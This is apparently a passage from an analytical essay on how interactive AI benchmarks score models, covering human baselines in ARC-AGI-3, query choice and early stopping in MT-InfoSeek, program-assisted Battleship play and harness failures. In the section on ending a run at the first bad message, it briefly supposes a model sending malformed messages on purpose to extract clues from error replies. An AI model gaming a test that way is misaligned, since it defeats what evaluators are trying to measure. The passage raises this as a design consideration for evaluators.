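momom2 also objects that the baseline is noisy. On some levels it is close to the fewest actions possible, and on others it is far above, so the same ratio can mean different things. With about ten players per game, and fewer on the late levels, this is bound to happen. In bp35, only two people finished the last level, so its baseline is simply the slower of the two.

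Switching to the median addresses the complaint that a model had to match an unusually good player. But the median covers only people who completed the level, while a model that fails a level gets zero for it. Leaving out failed runs is the same flaw that mean turns had in the example of models A and B. The people who drop out before a hard level are probably not the most efficient players, which would make the baseline on late levels stricter than a typical person's performance.

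An average person would score 40–80%, according to a rough estimate that momom2 made from the published graphs with help from Claude. That range is consistent with people finishing only 42% of their attempts at the public games. ARC Prize has released step-by-step records of all 342 of those attempts, so anyone can calculate the human score for the public games directly. A score of 100% is best read as "at least as efficient as the median successful player", which is well above the average participant.

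The baseline may be too lenient in another way. Participants earned $5 for solving a game and nothing for saving actions, and they had about 20 minutes per game, so it made sense to press keys quickly and see what happened. A model has no time pressure, and its reasoning doesn't count as actions. People paid to use as few actions as possible might have set a considerably lower baseline.

### Luck

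ARC Prize found at least one level where players could not know the best route from the start, and one early choice could put the minimum step count out of reach. If the baseline is the second-best player's count, two people who choose luckily could set a standard that an equally good but unlucky player could not meet. The median is less sensitive to luck, because about half the players who finish the level would have to be lucky to set such a standard.

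The higher cap helps the unlucky player in a different way, by letting fast levels make up for a slow one. Under the original cap of 1.0 this was impossible, and ARC Prize saw people finish below 100% because of one slow level, even when they were well ahead of the baseline on all the others. Suppose a player in the three-level game takes 9, 23 and 27 actions, and only level 2 is slower than the baseline. The player scores 92% under the old cap and 100% under the new one.

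This covers small accidents, but a player who takes 9, 40 and 27 actions still gets only 85%, even if the extra actions on level 2 were all due to bad luck. Over 55 games, such accidents should largely average out for a model. They matter more in the score for a single game, so a comparison of two models on one game should use repeated runs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the expected human advantage

The designers expected efficiency to distinguish people from AI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported early results from three public and three private games and described a "clear divide" in action efficiency. The winning agent of its competition, StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise acted more or less at random. It took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, or about 14,000 per level. ARC Prize's chart of human runs on the public games stops at 600 actions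 for a whole game, although some people needed more.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published action counts for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between turns. On the levels it completed, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline 96.0% of the time, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Excluding unfinished levels would be a serious weakness for a model that failed often, but Astra scored 98.6% in this configuration, so very few levels can be missing.

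Once a frontier model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, a pattern ARC Prize calls "binary-like". ARC Prize acknowledged that before the launch it had expected that an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. This remains true of brute-force agents.

SARBLOH, the agent that writes its own search programs, shows the same pattern with less success. In one run on the public games, it completed 143 of 183 levels, using a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline, but scored only 59.4%. Among the levels it completed, it matched or beat the human baseline on 66% and reached the 1.15 cap on 62%, so a large part of the missing score must come from the 40 levels it did not complete. Those levels were probably harder, and its action ratio might look worse if it had finished them.

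So the expected human advantage in number of actions has disappeared, at least against this baseline. ARC Prize interprets the action count as a measure of how much experience a player needed. That interpretation is more reliable for Astra than for the participants, who had little reason to spend minutes thinking to save a few key presses. The result shows that Astra can learn these games from less interaction than the median successful player used. It is not yet known whether Astra needs less interaction than people would if they tried to use as few actions as possible.

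The result also leaves little room for higher scores. Using half as many actions as the human reference gives a squared ratio of about 4, which the cap reduces to 1.15. To separate models that all finish nearly every level, evaluators will need the raw action counts or a stricter reference, such as the best first attempt by any person or the fewest actions possible for someone who already knows the game.

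## Choosing queries, using the replies and deciding when to stop

A step count doesn't show why a run failed. Suppose a model loses the four-number game when the number is 3. Any of three mistakes could have caused the loss, and all three get the same score. The model may have chosen poor queries, using its only two questions to ask whether the number is 1 and whether it is 2, and then guessed 4. It may have asked the two best questions but lost track of a reply and submitted 1. Or it may have stopped too soon, asking only whether the number is odd and then answering 1 while 3 was still possible.

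An evaluator can test each skill separately by taking the others out of the task:

| Skill | Ways to measure it alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing queries | Ask the model which facts it would need, without letting it search, or score each question by its expected information gain |
| Using replies | Give several models the same finished dialogue and compare their answers |
| Deciding when to stop | Check whether the replies determined the answer when the model stopped, and on which turn they first did |

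### Problems with several missing values

MT-InfoSeek uses all of these measures. In most of its problems, the solver can ask for the values of a fixed list of variables. Huang and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if learning their values always settles the answer, whatever the values turn out to be. The number $k$ is the size of the smallest sufficient set:

$$k = \min\{|S| : \text{every possible set of values for } S \text{ leaves only one answer}\}.$$

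Identifying a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle is a problem with $k = 3$, because telling all four apart requires the three questions about gills, eggs and feathers.

A run can take fewer questions, since gills alone identify the shark. Huang and colleagues say the penguin needs all three questions, but it does only if the solver asks about feathers last. The turtle is a better example because some sharks also lay eggs, so the solver can be sure of the turtle only after learning that the animal lays eggs and has neither gills nor feathers.

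The logic problems work the same way. The model reads a few facts about a person called Alice and a list of rules, such as "if Alice is busy, elated and uptight, she is elegant". It must find out whether Alice is elegant by asking about her other attributes, one per turn. The prompt states that the facts are insufficient and that the model must ask before answering. At $k = 2$ these problems have almost nine smallest sufficient sets on average, so Huang and colleagues designate one set and forbid questions about the alternatives.

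### Right answers from insufficient replies

Final sufficiency and final accuracy differ widely in these problems. For $k = 3$, the table gives both as percentages of runs. The last column is calculated from the first and shows the accuracy a model would have if it were always right when the replies determined the answer and tossed a coin otherwise.

| Model | Final sufficiency | Final accuracy | Accuracy with coin tosses |
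|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 90.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 61.8 | 63.8 |

The last two columns nearly match, so for these six models the accuracy figure adds almost nothing except lucky guesses, and it makes the gap between them look much smaller than it is. GPT-5 gathers enough information three and a half times as often as Qwen3-30B, but its accuracy is only about one and a half times as high. Qwen3-30B solves 98% of these problems when it receives the missing values, so its difficulty is not with deduction.

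The coin-toss pattern requires a true-or-false answer. In the arithmetic problems, which ask for a number, accuracy is usually equal to or slightly below sufficiency.

### Stopping too early and too late

Huang and colleagues also record how often a model keeps asking after the replies already determine the answer. Subtracting this from final sufficiency gives the share of runs that stopped on exactly the right turn. These are the results at $k = 3$ for the logic problems and for the gene problems in which the model must predict where the whole network settles:

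| Model | Problems | Ended without enough information | Stopped on the right turn | Asked more than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logic | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | Genes | 19.8% | 72.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Logic | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Genes | 11.7% | 80.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Logic | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Genes | 76.2% | 21.3% | 2.5% |

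None of the three models is good at recognising when to stop in the logic problems. GPT-5 does well on them because it errs on the side of asking, and an extra question only uses up a turn. This habit would be less attractive if each question were a blood test.

How cautious a model is also depends on the kind of problem. Gemini-3.1-Pro is 57 percentage points behind GPT-5 on final sufficiency in the logic problems but 8 points ahead in the gene problems. A benchmark with only one kind of problem would have made the ranking of these two models look more certain than it is.

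To test how much of the failure comes from stopping too early, Huang and colleagues reran the logic problems at $k = 3$ and rejected any answer given before the third question. The model could still choose any questions, and could stop after three even if they were useless.

| Model | Final sufficiency | With early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 65.7% |
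| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high reasoning | 81.8% | 82.5% |

Qwen3-30B almost doubled its score, so it could often find useful queries but had misjudged whether it needed them. The gains of the last two models could be due to chance. However, besides delaying the answer, a rejection also indicates to the model that it has misjudged its information, and Qwen3-30B made more queries afterwards than the rule required.

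### Estimating how much is missing

Models almost always notice that something is missing. When asked how many more attributes they would need, they answered "none" for only 0.6% of the logic problems. They were much worse at giving the right number. GPT-5 did so for 94% of problems at $k = 1$, 50% at $k = 2$ and 26% at $k = 3$. At $k = 2$, where the permitted answers included two smaller and two larger numbers, the models underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated.

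The results for individual models don't fit the explanation that models stop early because they underestimate how much is missing. At $k = 3$, Qwen3-30B estimated the number correctly in 41% of problems, more often than any other model, but gathered enough information in only 28% of runs. GPT-5 estimated it correctly far less often but gathered enough almost every time. An estimate made before the first question seems to be a poor predictor of what a model will do once replies arrive, so it cannot replace an actual run.

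### Naming the missing facts and finding them

In another test without replies, the model has to list the attributes it would ask about. At $k = 2$, no model named exactly the designated set in more than 40% of the problems, and at $k = 3$ none did so in more than 20%. Telling the model how many attributes to name helped a little. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, improved from 22% to 35% at $k = 2$.

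The same models do much better when they can ask one question at a time. GPT-5 names the exact set in 18% of problems at $k = 3$, but its final sufficiency in real runs is 96%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a run allows up to ten questions and the list has to be exact. Still, a model that can't plan the whole search in advance can often complete it by reacting to the replies.

A poor first question does limited damage. Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question hit the designated set with runs in which the first missed and the second hit. Final sufficiency differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by no more than 10 for all 14. In one run of the second kind, gpt-oss-20B had to find out whether Alice was elegant, and the designated attributes were busy, sincere and uptight. It first asked whether she was versatile, then whether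 she was busy.

This comparison covers only models that recovered on the next turn, so it leaves out runs with two misses in a row, where a lasting misunderstanding would show. But the correlations across models point the same way, suggesting that persistence matters more than a good start on harder problems. At $k = 1$, models with more accurate questions in the first three turns reached sufficiency more often (correlation 0.60). At $k = 3$, that correlation was gone (−0.05), while the correlation between reaching sufficiency and the number of turns had risen from 0.19 to 0.66.

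A model's written reasoning gives some indication of whether it will recover from a poor first question. When its first-turn plan concentrated on attributes from the designated set, the model was more likely to ask about one of them on the second turn, even if its first question had been about something outside the set. General remarks such as "I need more information" did not predict what the model would ask next.

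### Several questions in one turn

The evaluator can let a model ask four questions in one message or one question in each of four turns. In the logic and gene problems, asking one question per turn often led to higher final sufficiency for the same total number of questions. This is expected if a reply changes which question is worth asking next, as it does in binary search.

In the arithmetic problems, asking one question per turn often led to worse results. The model sees a system of equations with some quantities missing and can work out from the equations alone which ones it needs. The replies supply numbers but don't change which quantities are needed, so extra turns don't help and give the model more chances to stop asking too early. With four quantities missing, gpt-oss-120B asked for only 2.4 on average and obtained enough information in 60% of runs, compared with 99.9% when one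 was missing. GPT-5-mini asked for all four almost every time and obtained enough information in 99.8% of runs.

In a second kind of failure, the model had everything it needed and still got the sum wrong. This happened in at least 28% of the same gpt-oss-120B runs, since only 32% ended with the right answer.

### The order of questions in diagnosis

A doctor's questions have an order, because one finding determines which test makes sense next. In MT-InfoSeek's clinical problems, the pathway for pelvic pain starts with whether the pain is acute or chronic, and later steps include a pregnancy test and an examination of the abdomen with a camera. The model has to reach the right recommendation without seeing the pathway. It gets a list of permitted questions, some of which are distractors from unrelated pathways.

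When a model obtained every necessary finding, it was generally more accurate if it had asked for them in the pathway's order, especially with three or four missing findings and many distractors. In a regression, the share of necessary findings obtained was the best predictor of accuracy, and the order was usually the second best.

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy, but their data show only an association, which could have another cause. The findings are the same in any order, and a model that asks in a strange order may not know the diagnostic pathway, which would also make it more likely to misread the findings. To check for this, they gave four models all 59 pathways to consult. Accuracy rose and the association remained, so not knowing the pathway is not the whole explanation. However, a model might still fail to find or follow the right page.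 Presenting one set of findings to the same model in different orders would show whether order itself affects accuracy.

How well models follow the order also explains little of the difference between them. With four missing findings and no distractors, Qwen3-30B followed the order better than Gemini-3-Flash, scoring 0.84 against 0.76. But it chose the right recommendation in only 40% of runs, compared with 79% for Gemini-3-Flash. It had obtained only 60% of the necessary findings, compared with 85% for Gemini-3-Flash.

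### The same dialogue with different solvers

In Twenty Questions, the solver writes its own questions, so there is no fixed list of missing variables. Huang and colleagues instead score each question by the share of the remaining uncertainty it is expected to remove, using a list of candidate objects that the solver never sees. A human annotator compared 200 pairs of questions and preferred the higher-scoring one 76.5% of the time.

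Models that ask better questions often get better results, but not always. With Qwen3-30B as the responder, gpt-oss-20B's questions about common things were expected to remove 17.8% of the remaining uncertainty on average, slightly more than Gemini-3-Flash's 16.8%. But gpt-oss-20B identified 21% of the targets, while Gemini-3-Flash identified 46%.

To look for the cause of failures, Huang and colleagues use a transfer test, in which they give a completed dialogue to several models other than the one that asked the questions and have each name the object. Stronger models succeed more often. Since every model reads the same dialogue, the difference can't come from the choice of questions or from luck with the replies. Some of the original failures must have happened after the solver had obtained useful evidence.

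The test does not separate careful reading from general knowledge. Naming an object from twenty replies requires both remembering the replies and knowing which objects fit them. A stronger model may also guess better when several objects remain possible. The test would be more informative on dialogues whose replies leave only one candidate, because a wrong answer could not then be due to bad luck.

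Most runs go wrong late. Early questions rule out large groups, such as everything that is not alive, and uncertainty falls quickly. Later, the remaining candidates resemble one another, more replies are borderline, and uncertainty levels off.

### Committing too early

In the Active Probing Benchmark, telling the remaining candidates apart late in a run is especially hard because the targets are obscure Wikipedia titles. A run succeeds if the model names the title within 15 rounds. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models at 33.4%, ranging from 25% in computer science to 39% in economics.

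Cheng and colleagues also found that several models with built-in reasoning did worse than versions of the same model without it:

| Model | Success rate | Wrong guesses at the title per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3 (no reasoning) | 16.4% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 7.2% | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (no reasoning) | 12.6% | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (reasoning) | 6.6% | 2.98 |
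| Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning | 13.0% | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 12.5% | 2.20 |

The reasoning traces of the open models suggest why. These models tend to list a few specific titles first, then ask questions to confirm one of them. If the real title isn't on the list, the replies give little information about where to look instead. DeepSeek R1 used about a third of its rounds on wrong guesses, each ruling out only one title among millions. In a run about the immune disease reticular dysgenesis, it responded to a wrong guess by listing more diseases, then asked a question to tell them apart.

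The claim that reasoning hurts performance is based on two pairs of open models, because the third open reasoning model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, has no version without reasoning. The two Gemini models differ by half a point, and the top-scoring model, GPT-5, is a reasoning model.

MT-InfoSeek, however, includes newer evidence that extra reasoning can help. In its logic problems at $k = 3$, raising the reasoning setting from medium to high increased final sufficiency from 51% to 82% for gpt-oss-20B and from 69% to 90% for gpt-oss-120B. In the gene problems, it made almost no difference. Extra reasoning seems to help where a model can deduce the next question from written rules. On the obscure titles, R1 and Qwen3 used it to elaborate on their first ideas.

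Cheng and colleagues' paper is from October 2026, but every model in it dates from 2025 or earlier, so GPT-5's 33% success rate does not indicate what a model from late 2026 would score. The more recent Gemini-3.1-Pro did very well on the gene problems but poorly on the logic problems, so premature stopping persisted in that generation but depended more on the task.

### Corrections and irrelevant text

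Fan and colleagues interfere with the replies to test how models use them. In their first test, the responder gives a false reply to the model's second query and corrects it on the next turn. In another, they add irrelevant sentences to the rules and meaningless fragments to the replies without changing the evidence.

| Model | Ordinary games | With a corrected reply | With irrelevant text | Mean turns, solved ordinary games |
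|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21% | 57.56% | 70.30% | 6.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17% | 36.69% | 42.84% | 7.92 |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49% | 40.21% | 44.19% | 13.63 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.67% | 35.99% | 40.34% | 10.09 |

Irrelevant text lowered the models' scores by 1 to 6 percentage points. It seems to do more damage when it is mixed in with the evidence the model has to follow. The amount of text is probably not the cause, because leaving the whole record of another, finished game in the context did not lower scores, and Gemini-3.1-pro's score rose by 3 points.

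The correction lowered scores much more, by up to 17 points. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to revise beliefs. A model that has concluded something from the false reply must withdraw that conclusion, and everything that followed from it, while keeping its other conclusions.

Some of the loss may simply arise because a submitted answer ends the run at once, so a model that answers straight after the second reply never gets the correction. Suppose the hidden number is 3, and the model asks whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 2. The first reply is a truthful yes and the second a false no. The model correctly infers 1 from these replies, submits it and fails. A model that used an extra turn to check its answer would see the correction and succeed.

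The figures are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-pro, which normally need the fewest turns, lost 25% and 22% of their successes, while Deepseek-3.2, which needs the most, lost 12%. Many of the games take more than two queries, so early submission is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Counting only the runs that lasted until the correction would show how much of the drop reflects difficulty revising beliefs.

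### Discarding evidence

A model that knows why its answer is right should also know which evidence it didn't need. To test this, Fan and colleagues give the model the replies to every legal query in a game and ask for the answer. They then ask it which replies were unnecessary, delete the ones it names, and have it solve the game again using the rest.

Gemini-3.1-pro discarded 83% of the replies, and its success rate fell by 22 percentage points to 48.87%. GPT-5.4 discarded 76% and fell by 17 points. Deepseek-3.2 discarded only 65%, but its success rate fell the most, by 24 points to 18.21% of games.

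A model can sometimes discard most of the replies without making a mistake. The four-number game has six legal queries, but if the number is 3, the reply to "equal to 3?" is enough to identify it. The other five replies, or 83%, are unnecessary.

But a different selection would work too, because the replies to "odd?" and "greater than 2?" identify the number without the direct question. Each reply is therefore unnecessary as long as the right others remain. A model that judges the replies one at a time could truthfully mark all six as unnecessary, and deleting them all would leave no evidence. The fall in success shows that models don't reliably pick out a set of evidence that supports the answer. Part of the fall may come from the question being unclear about whether to judge the replies singly or together. Asking the model for the smallest set it would keep would avoid this ambiguity.

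### Calculating the value of a question

If models choose poor questions or misuse the replies, a program can take over part of the work. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a version of the board game Battleship. Four ships are hidden on a grid of 64 squares. One player, the Captain, has up to 40 shots to sink them and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers them. GPT-5 was the Spotter in all the model games, so that differences in the replies would not affect the comparison.

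The study gives the Captain three kinds of help, all based on a large sample of boards that fit the shots and replies so far. After each reply, the program gives less weight to the boards that contradict it but does not delete them, because the Spotter sometimes makes mistakes.

The first kind of help is with choosing the question. The language model proposes up to ten questions, and each is translated into a short Python program that runs on every sampled board. The share of boards on which the answer would be yes determines the question's expected information gain. Grand and colleagues assume that one reply in ten is wrong, so the expected gain is at most 0.531 bits instead of 1. A question reaches that maximum if the answer would be yes on half the boards, but brings only 0.211 bits if it would be yes on a tenth of them.

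The second kind of help aims each shot at the square that contains a ship on the largest weighted share of boards. The third decides whether to ask a question or shoot. It estimates the best shot's chance of hitting after one more question, and asks only if that chance, slightly discounted, is higher than the best shot's chance now.

The table gives the average information gain per question in bits and a targeting score from 0 to 1. The score is high when a player finds most of the ships and wastes few shots.

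| Captain | Help | Information gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | none | 0.242 | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout | questions | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout | shots | 0.266 | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout | questions and shots | 0.479 | 0.741 |
| Llama-4-Scout | all three | 0.490 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | none | 0.296 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | questions | 0.476 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o | shots | 0.348 | 0.727 |
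| GPT-4o | all three | 0.513 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | none | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5 | questions and shots | 0.499 | 0.722 |
| People | none | 0.351 | 0.615 |

Choosing better questions almost doubled the information that Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, could expect from each one. It also nearly eliminated questions whose answers were already certain, which had made up 18.5% of the total. But the model still shot badly, and its targeting score hardly changed. Help with the shots alone raised the score by 0.318.

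The weaker models therefore struggled mainly to use the replies, which agrees with the transfer test in Twenty Questions. Better questions did help once the program also chose the shots, raising Llama-4-Scout from 0.685 to 0.741.

When to ask mattered less. Without help, Llama-4-Scout tended to use all its questions at the start of the game, when it had no hits to ask about. People and GPT-5 asked roughly eight questions and saved some for later. Help with timing spread the questions out and added another 0.023 to the score.

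GPT-5 gained almost nothing from help with questions and shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar internally. GPT-5 cost about $144 for 54 games, compared with $1.44 for Llama-4-Scout with all three kinds of help. With that help, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same board.

The approach also worked in the game Guess Who?, where the solver had to identify one of 100 characters with eight yes-or-no questions and a single guess. Help with the questions and the final guess raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Seven yes-or-no replies can in principle distinguish 128 characters, so the solver could waste only one question.

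### Whether an aided score still measures the model

Grand and colleagues included a player that uses no language model and asks no questions. It shoots at the square that most often holds a ship in the sampled boards, and it scored 0.614, the same as the human average and well above GPT-4o's unaided 0.450. So a program without a language model can achieve most of Llama-4-Scout's improvement from 0.367 to 0.764. Adding Llama-4-Scout's own questions raises the program's score to 0.685, and the rest of the improvement comes from selecting among those questions and timing them.

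An aided score therefore measures the model and program together. It is useful for deciding how to build a good Battleship player, but it is misleading as a measure of the model, because the program keeps track of what remains possible and acts on it, which are the two things the test was meant to examine. The program also has built-in information about how the boards are made, since the researchers wrote the code that samples them.

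How much of the model's work the help replaces depends on the problem. *BED-LLM* applies the same general method, Bayesian experimental design, to Twenty Questions. Nobody can write a generator for every object a player might think of, so the candidates and their probabilities have to come from a language model. If that model is the one under test, its knowledge and its judgement of what each reply excludes still affect the result, even when the question is finally chosen by a formula.

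The difference between the aided and unaided scores is the most useful figure for an evaluator. If help with one skill raises the score a great deal, the model was weak in that skill, as Llama-4-Scout was in using replies. If help doesn't change the score, as with GPT-5, either the model already had the skill or some other weakness limited its score. The first explanation is more likely for GPT-5, because its unaided score of 0.716 was well above the human average.

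## How message rules, memory and tools change the score

Every interactive test depends on a harness, the software that carries messages between the model and the responder, applies the protocol, counts the queries and controls what the model sees on its next turn. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the official ARC-AGI-3 games at the "high" reasoning setting, the model scored 54.8% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

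### One turn through the harness

Take the four-number game again, with 3 as the hidden number. The harness sends the model the rules and the record so far, and the model wants to ask whether the number is greater than 2. In the loop of Fan and colleagues, its message goes through five steps, and something can fail at each:

1. **Parsing.** The harness looks for the required tags. If the model asks "Is the number greater than 2?" in plain English, without tags, the question is a good one but the run ends as a format error.
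2. **Checking.** The harness tests whether the text between the tags is legal. A "greater than" query with no number in it also ends the run.
3. **Counting.** The turn counts towards the budget. If the budget runs out before the model submits an answer, the run ends as a timeout.
4. **Answering.** The responder replies yes. A faulty responder would mislead the model at this point.
5. **Recording.** The harness adds the query and the reply to the history. The model can't use anything that the harness leaves out.

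When the solver is a program, as in InteractBench, the harness runs it and the responder as two separate processes that exchange lines of text. Many programming languages hold output in a buffer and send it in blocks. If the solver writes a query without emptying the buffer, it waits for a reply while the responder waits for the query. A limit on processor time doesn't stop this, because a waiting program uses almost no processor time. Li and colleagues therefore also limit elapsed time.

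### Why programs fail on InteractBench

Li and colleagues give each failed run one of eight labels. Several faults can occur in the same run, so they apply the labels in a fixed order. Compilation errors, crashes, time or memory overruns and stalls come first. If none of these occurred, they check for a breach of the protocol, then for too many queries, and only then for a wrong answer. The table gives each label's share of four models' failures, in per cent:

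| Failure | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 2.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Crashes | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Exceeds the time limit | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Exceeds the memory limit | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stalls | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| Breaks the protocol | 12.0 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Sends too many queries | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
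| Gives a wrong answer | 62.4 | 61.2 | 50.5 | 42.4 |

Wrong answers are the most common failure for all 16 model configurations in the study. The wrong-answer label is assigned last, so it covers only programs that ran properly, obeyed the protocol and stayed within the budget. It doesn't distinguish programs that asked the wrong questions from those that misused the replies.

GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, with stalls making up 40.1% of its failures, or about 30% of all the programs it wrote. The cases that Li and colleagues examined suggest that it often treats an interactive problem as an ordinary one and writes a program that waits for input that never comes. Wrong answers make up 71% of its other failures, which is close to the figure for other models. Its score therefore understates how often it can find a workable search.

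Li and colleagues note that query overruns are a larger share of failures for the strongest models than for weak ones, and conclude that strong models follow the protocol but still manage the budget badly. These shares are misleading because strong models have fewer failures overall. As a share of all programs, overruns come to 5.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and 4.6% for GPT-5.2, compared with 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.0% for the older GPT-4.1. The two leading models are no more prone to overruns than the other two, but they have fewer failures of other kinds.

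Some protocol errors have little to do with the search. In one Codeforces problem with a budget of two queries, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program that looks for a suitable pair of positions to ask about. If it finds none, both positions keep the placeholder value −1, and the program sends them anyway. The responder rejected this message before counting any queries. In another attempt, the model followed the same plan but added a line that falls back on positions 1 and 2, and that program passed.

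### Templates and repeated repair

If many failures are mechanical, a harness could prevent them by giving the model a ready-made template for input and output. Li and colleagues tried this with five model configurations in four programming languages. In C++, their default language, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 6.0% to 13.1% in Python. Python programs written without the template stalled more often, so the template corrected a common fault. But with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.9% in Python without the template and 28.9% with it.

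Repeated repair also works mainly on mechanical faults. For GPT-5.2's five rounds of repair, the published percentages convert into whole numbers of unsolved problems:

| Failure | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the protocol | 21 | 4 |
| Does not compile | 6 | 1 |
| Stalls, or exceeds the time or memory limit | 13 | 6 |
| Sends too many queries | 17 | 14 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 92 | 65 |
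| Crashes | 2 | 14 |
| All unsolved problems | 151 | 104 |

Repair removed less than a third of the wrong answers and hardly any of the overruns, in which the program sent too many queries. A report of an overrun does not include a better way to search. Crashes increased, which suggests that some repairs replaced one fault with another.

### Ending a run at the first bad message

In Fan and colleagues' games, the model writes each message itself and cannot correct it afterward. Gemini-3.1-pro had the highest success rate but also the most format errors. It made 316 of them and timed out only once.

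Fan and colleagues don't state how many runs these counts cover. If the counts cover each instance once, as assumed earlier, Gemini-3.1-pro failed about 611 times, and format errors account for 52% of those failures. The last column of the table gives the success rate in runs without a format error, under the same assumption.

| Model | Timeouts | Format errors | Share of failures | Success rate | Success rate without format errors |
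|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 1 | 316 | 52% | 74.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 122 | 10% | 49.2% | 51.8% |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 20 | 195 | 15% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-max | 15 | 171 | 13% | 43.7% | 47.1% |

The assumption can't be exactly right. Gemini-3.1-pro's published success rate at the easiest level is 81.31%, which would be 385.4 of the 474 games, so a few runs are probably missing or repeated. If the published success rates had left out format errors, the 316 would be 37% of its unsuccessful runs. Either way, message format hurt this model far more than it hurt the others. If the interrupted runs had gone as well as the rest, its lead over GPT-5.4 would have been 34 percentage points instead of 25.

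A strict rule also penalises long searches. Gemini-3.1-pro made a format error in about 13% of runs. If a typical run lasts seven messages, that is about one error per 50 messages. At that rate, a third of 20-message runs would fail, however well the model reasoned.

Still, there are good reasons to be strict about message format. Programming contests reject malformed queries, and other software can't use a message it can't read. Allowing retries can also leak information. In a game that hides the length of a list, the reply "position out of range" would give the model a clue about the length without a valid query, and the model could send bad messages on purpose to get more clues.

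A harness can avoid most of these problems by replying to every bad message with the same fixed sentence, counting it as a turn, and allowing only one or two bad messages per run. The evaluator can still calculate a strict score from these runs by treating any run with a bad message as a failure. If the harness instead stops a run at the first bad message, the evaluator can't calculate a score that allows retries, because nobody knows how the run would have continued. A limited retry is therefore the better rule for a test of reasoning, as long as the evaluator reports format errors separately.

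### What the model can still see

Recording, the last step of the turn, matters more as runs get longer. A harness can lose the model's earlier reasoning or the earlier queries and replies.

Suppose the model in the four-number game has learned that the number is odd and greater than 2. If the harness discards its reasoning but keeps both replies, the model can work out again that the number is 3, which takes only more computation. If the harness discards the first reply, the remaining one shows only that the number is greater than 2, so the model cannot determine by reasoning whether it is 3 or 4. The model has to ask again, unless it wrote the result in a note that the harness kept.

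Both losses occurred in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test opened in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, which was still low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before its visible reply. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

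The 175,000-character limit allows at most about 42 screens, since each screen has 4,096 cells. Some levels take people around 50 actions, and a model that explored more than people did could lose its first observations of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced the older part with a summary (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer worked out the game again before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

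The correct baseline for this comparison is 13.3%, because the better-known 7.8% comes from the official test set. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it sells the product that the two settings belong to. But ARC Prize's own tests of the next model showed an even larger effect.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses

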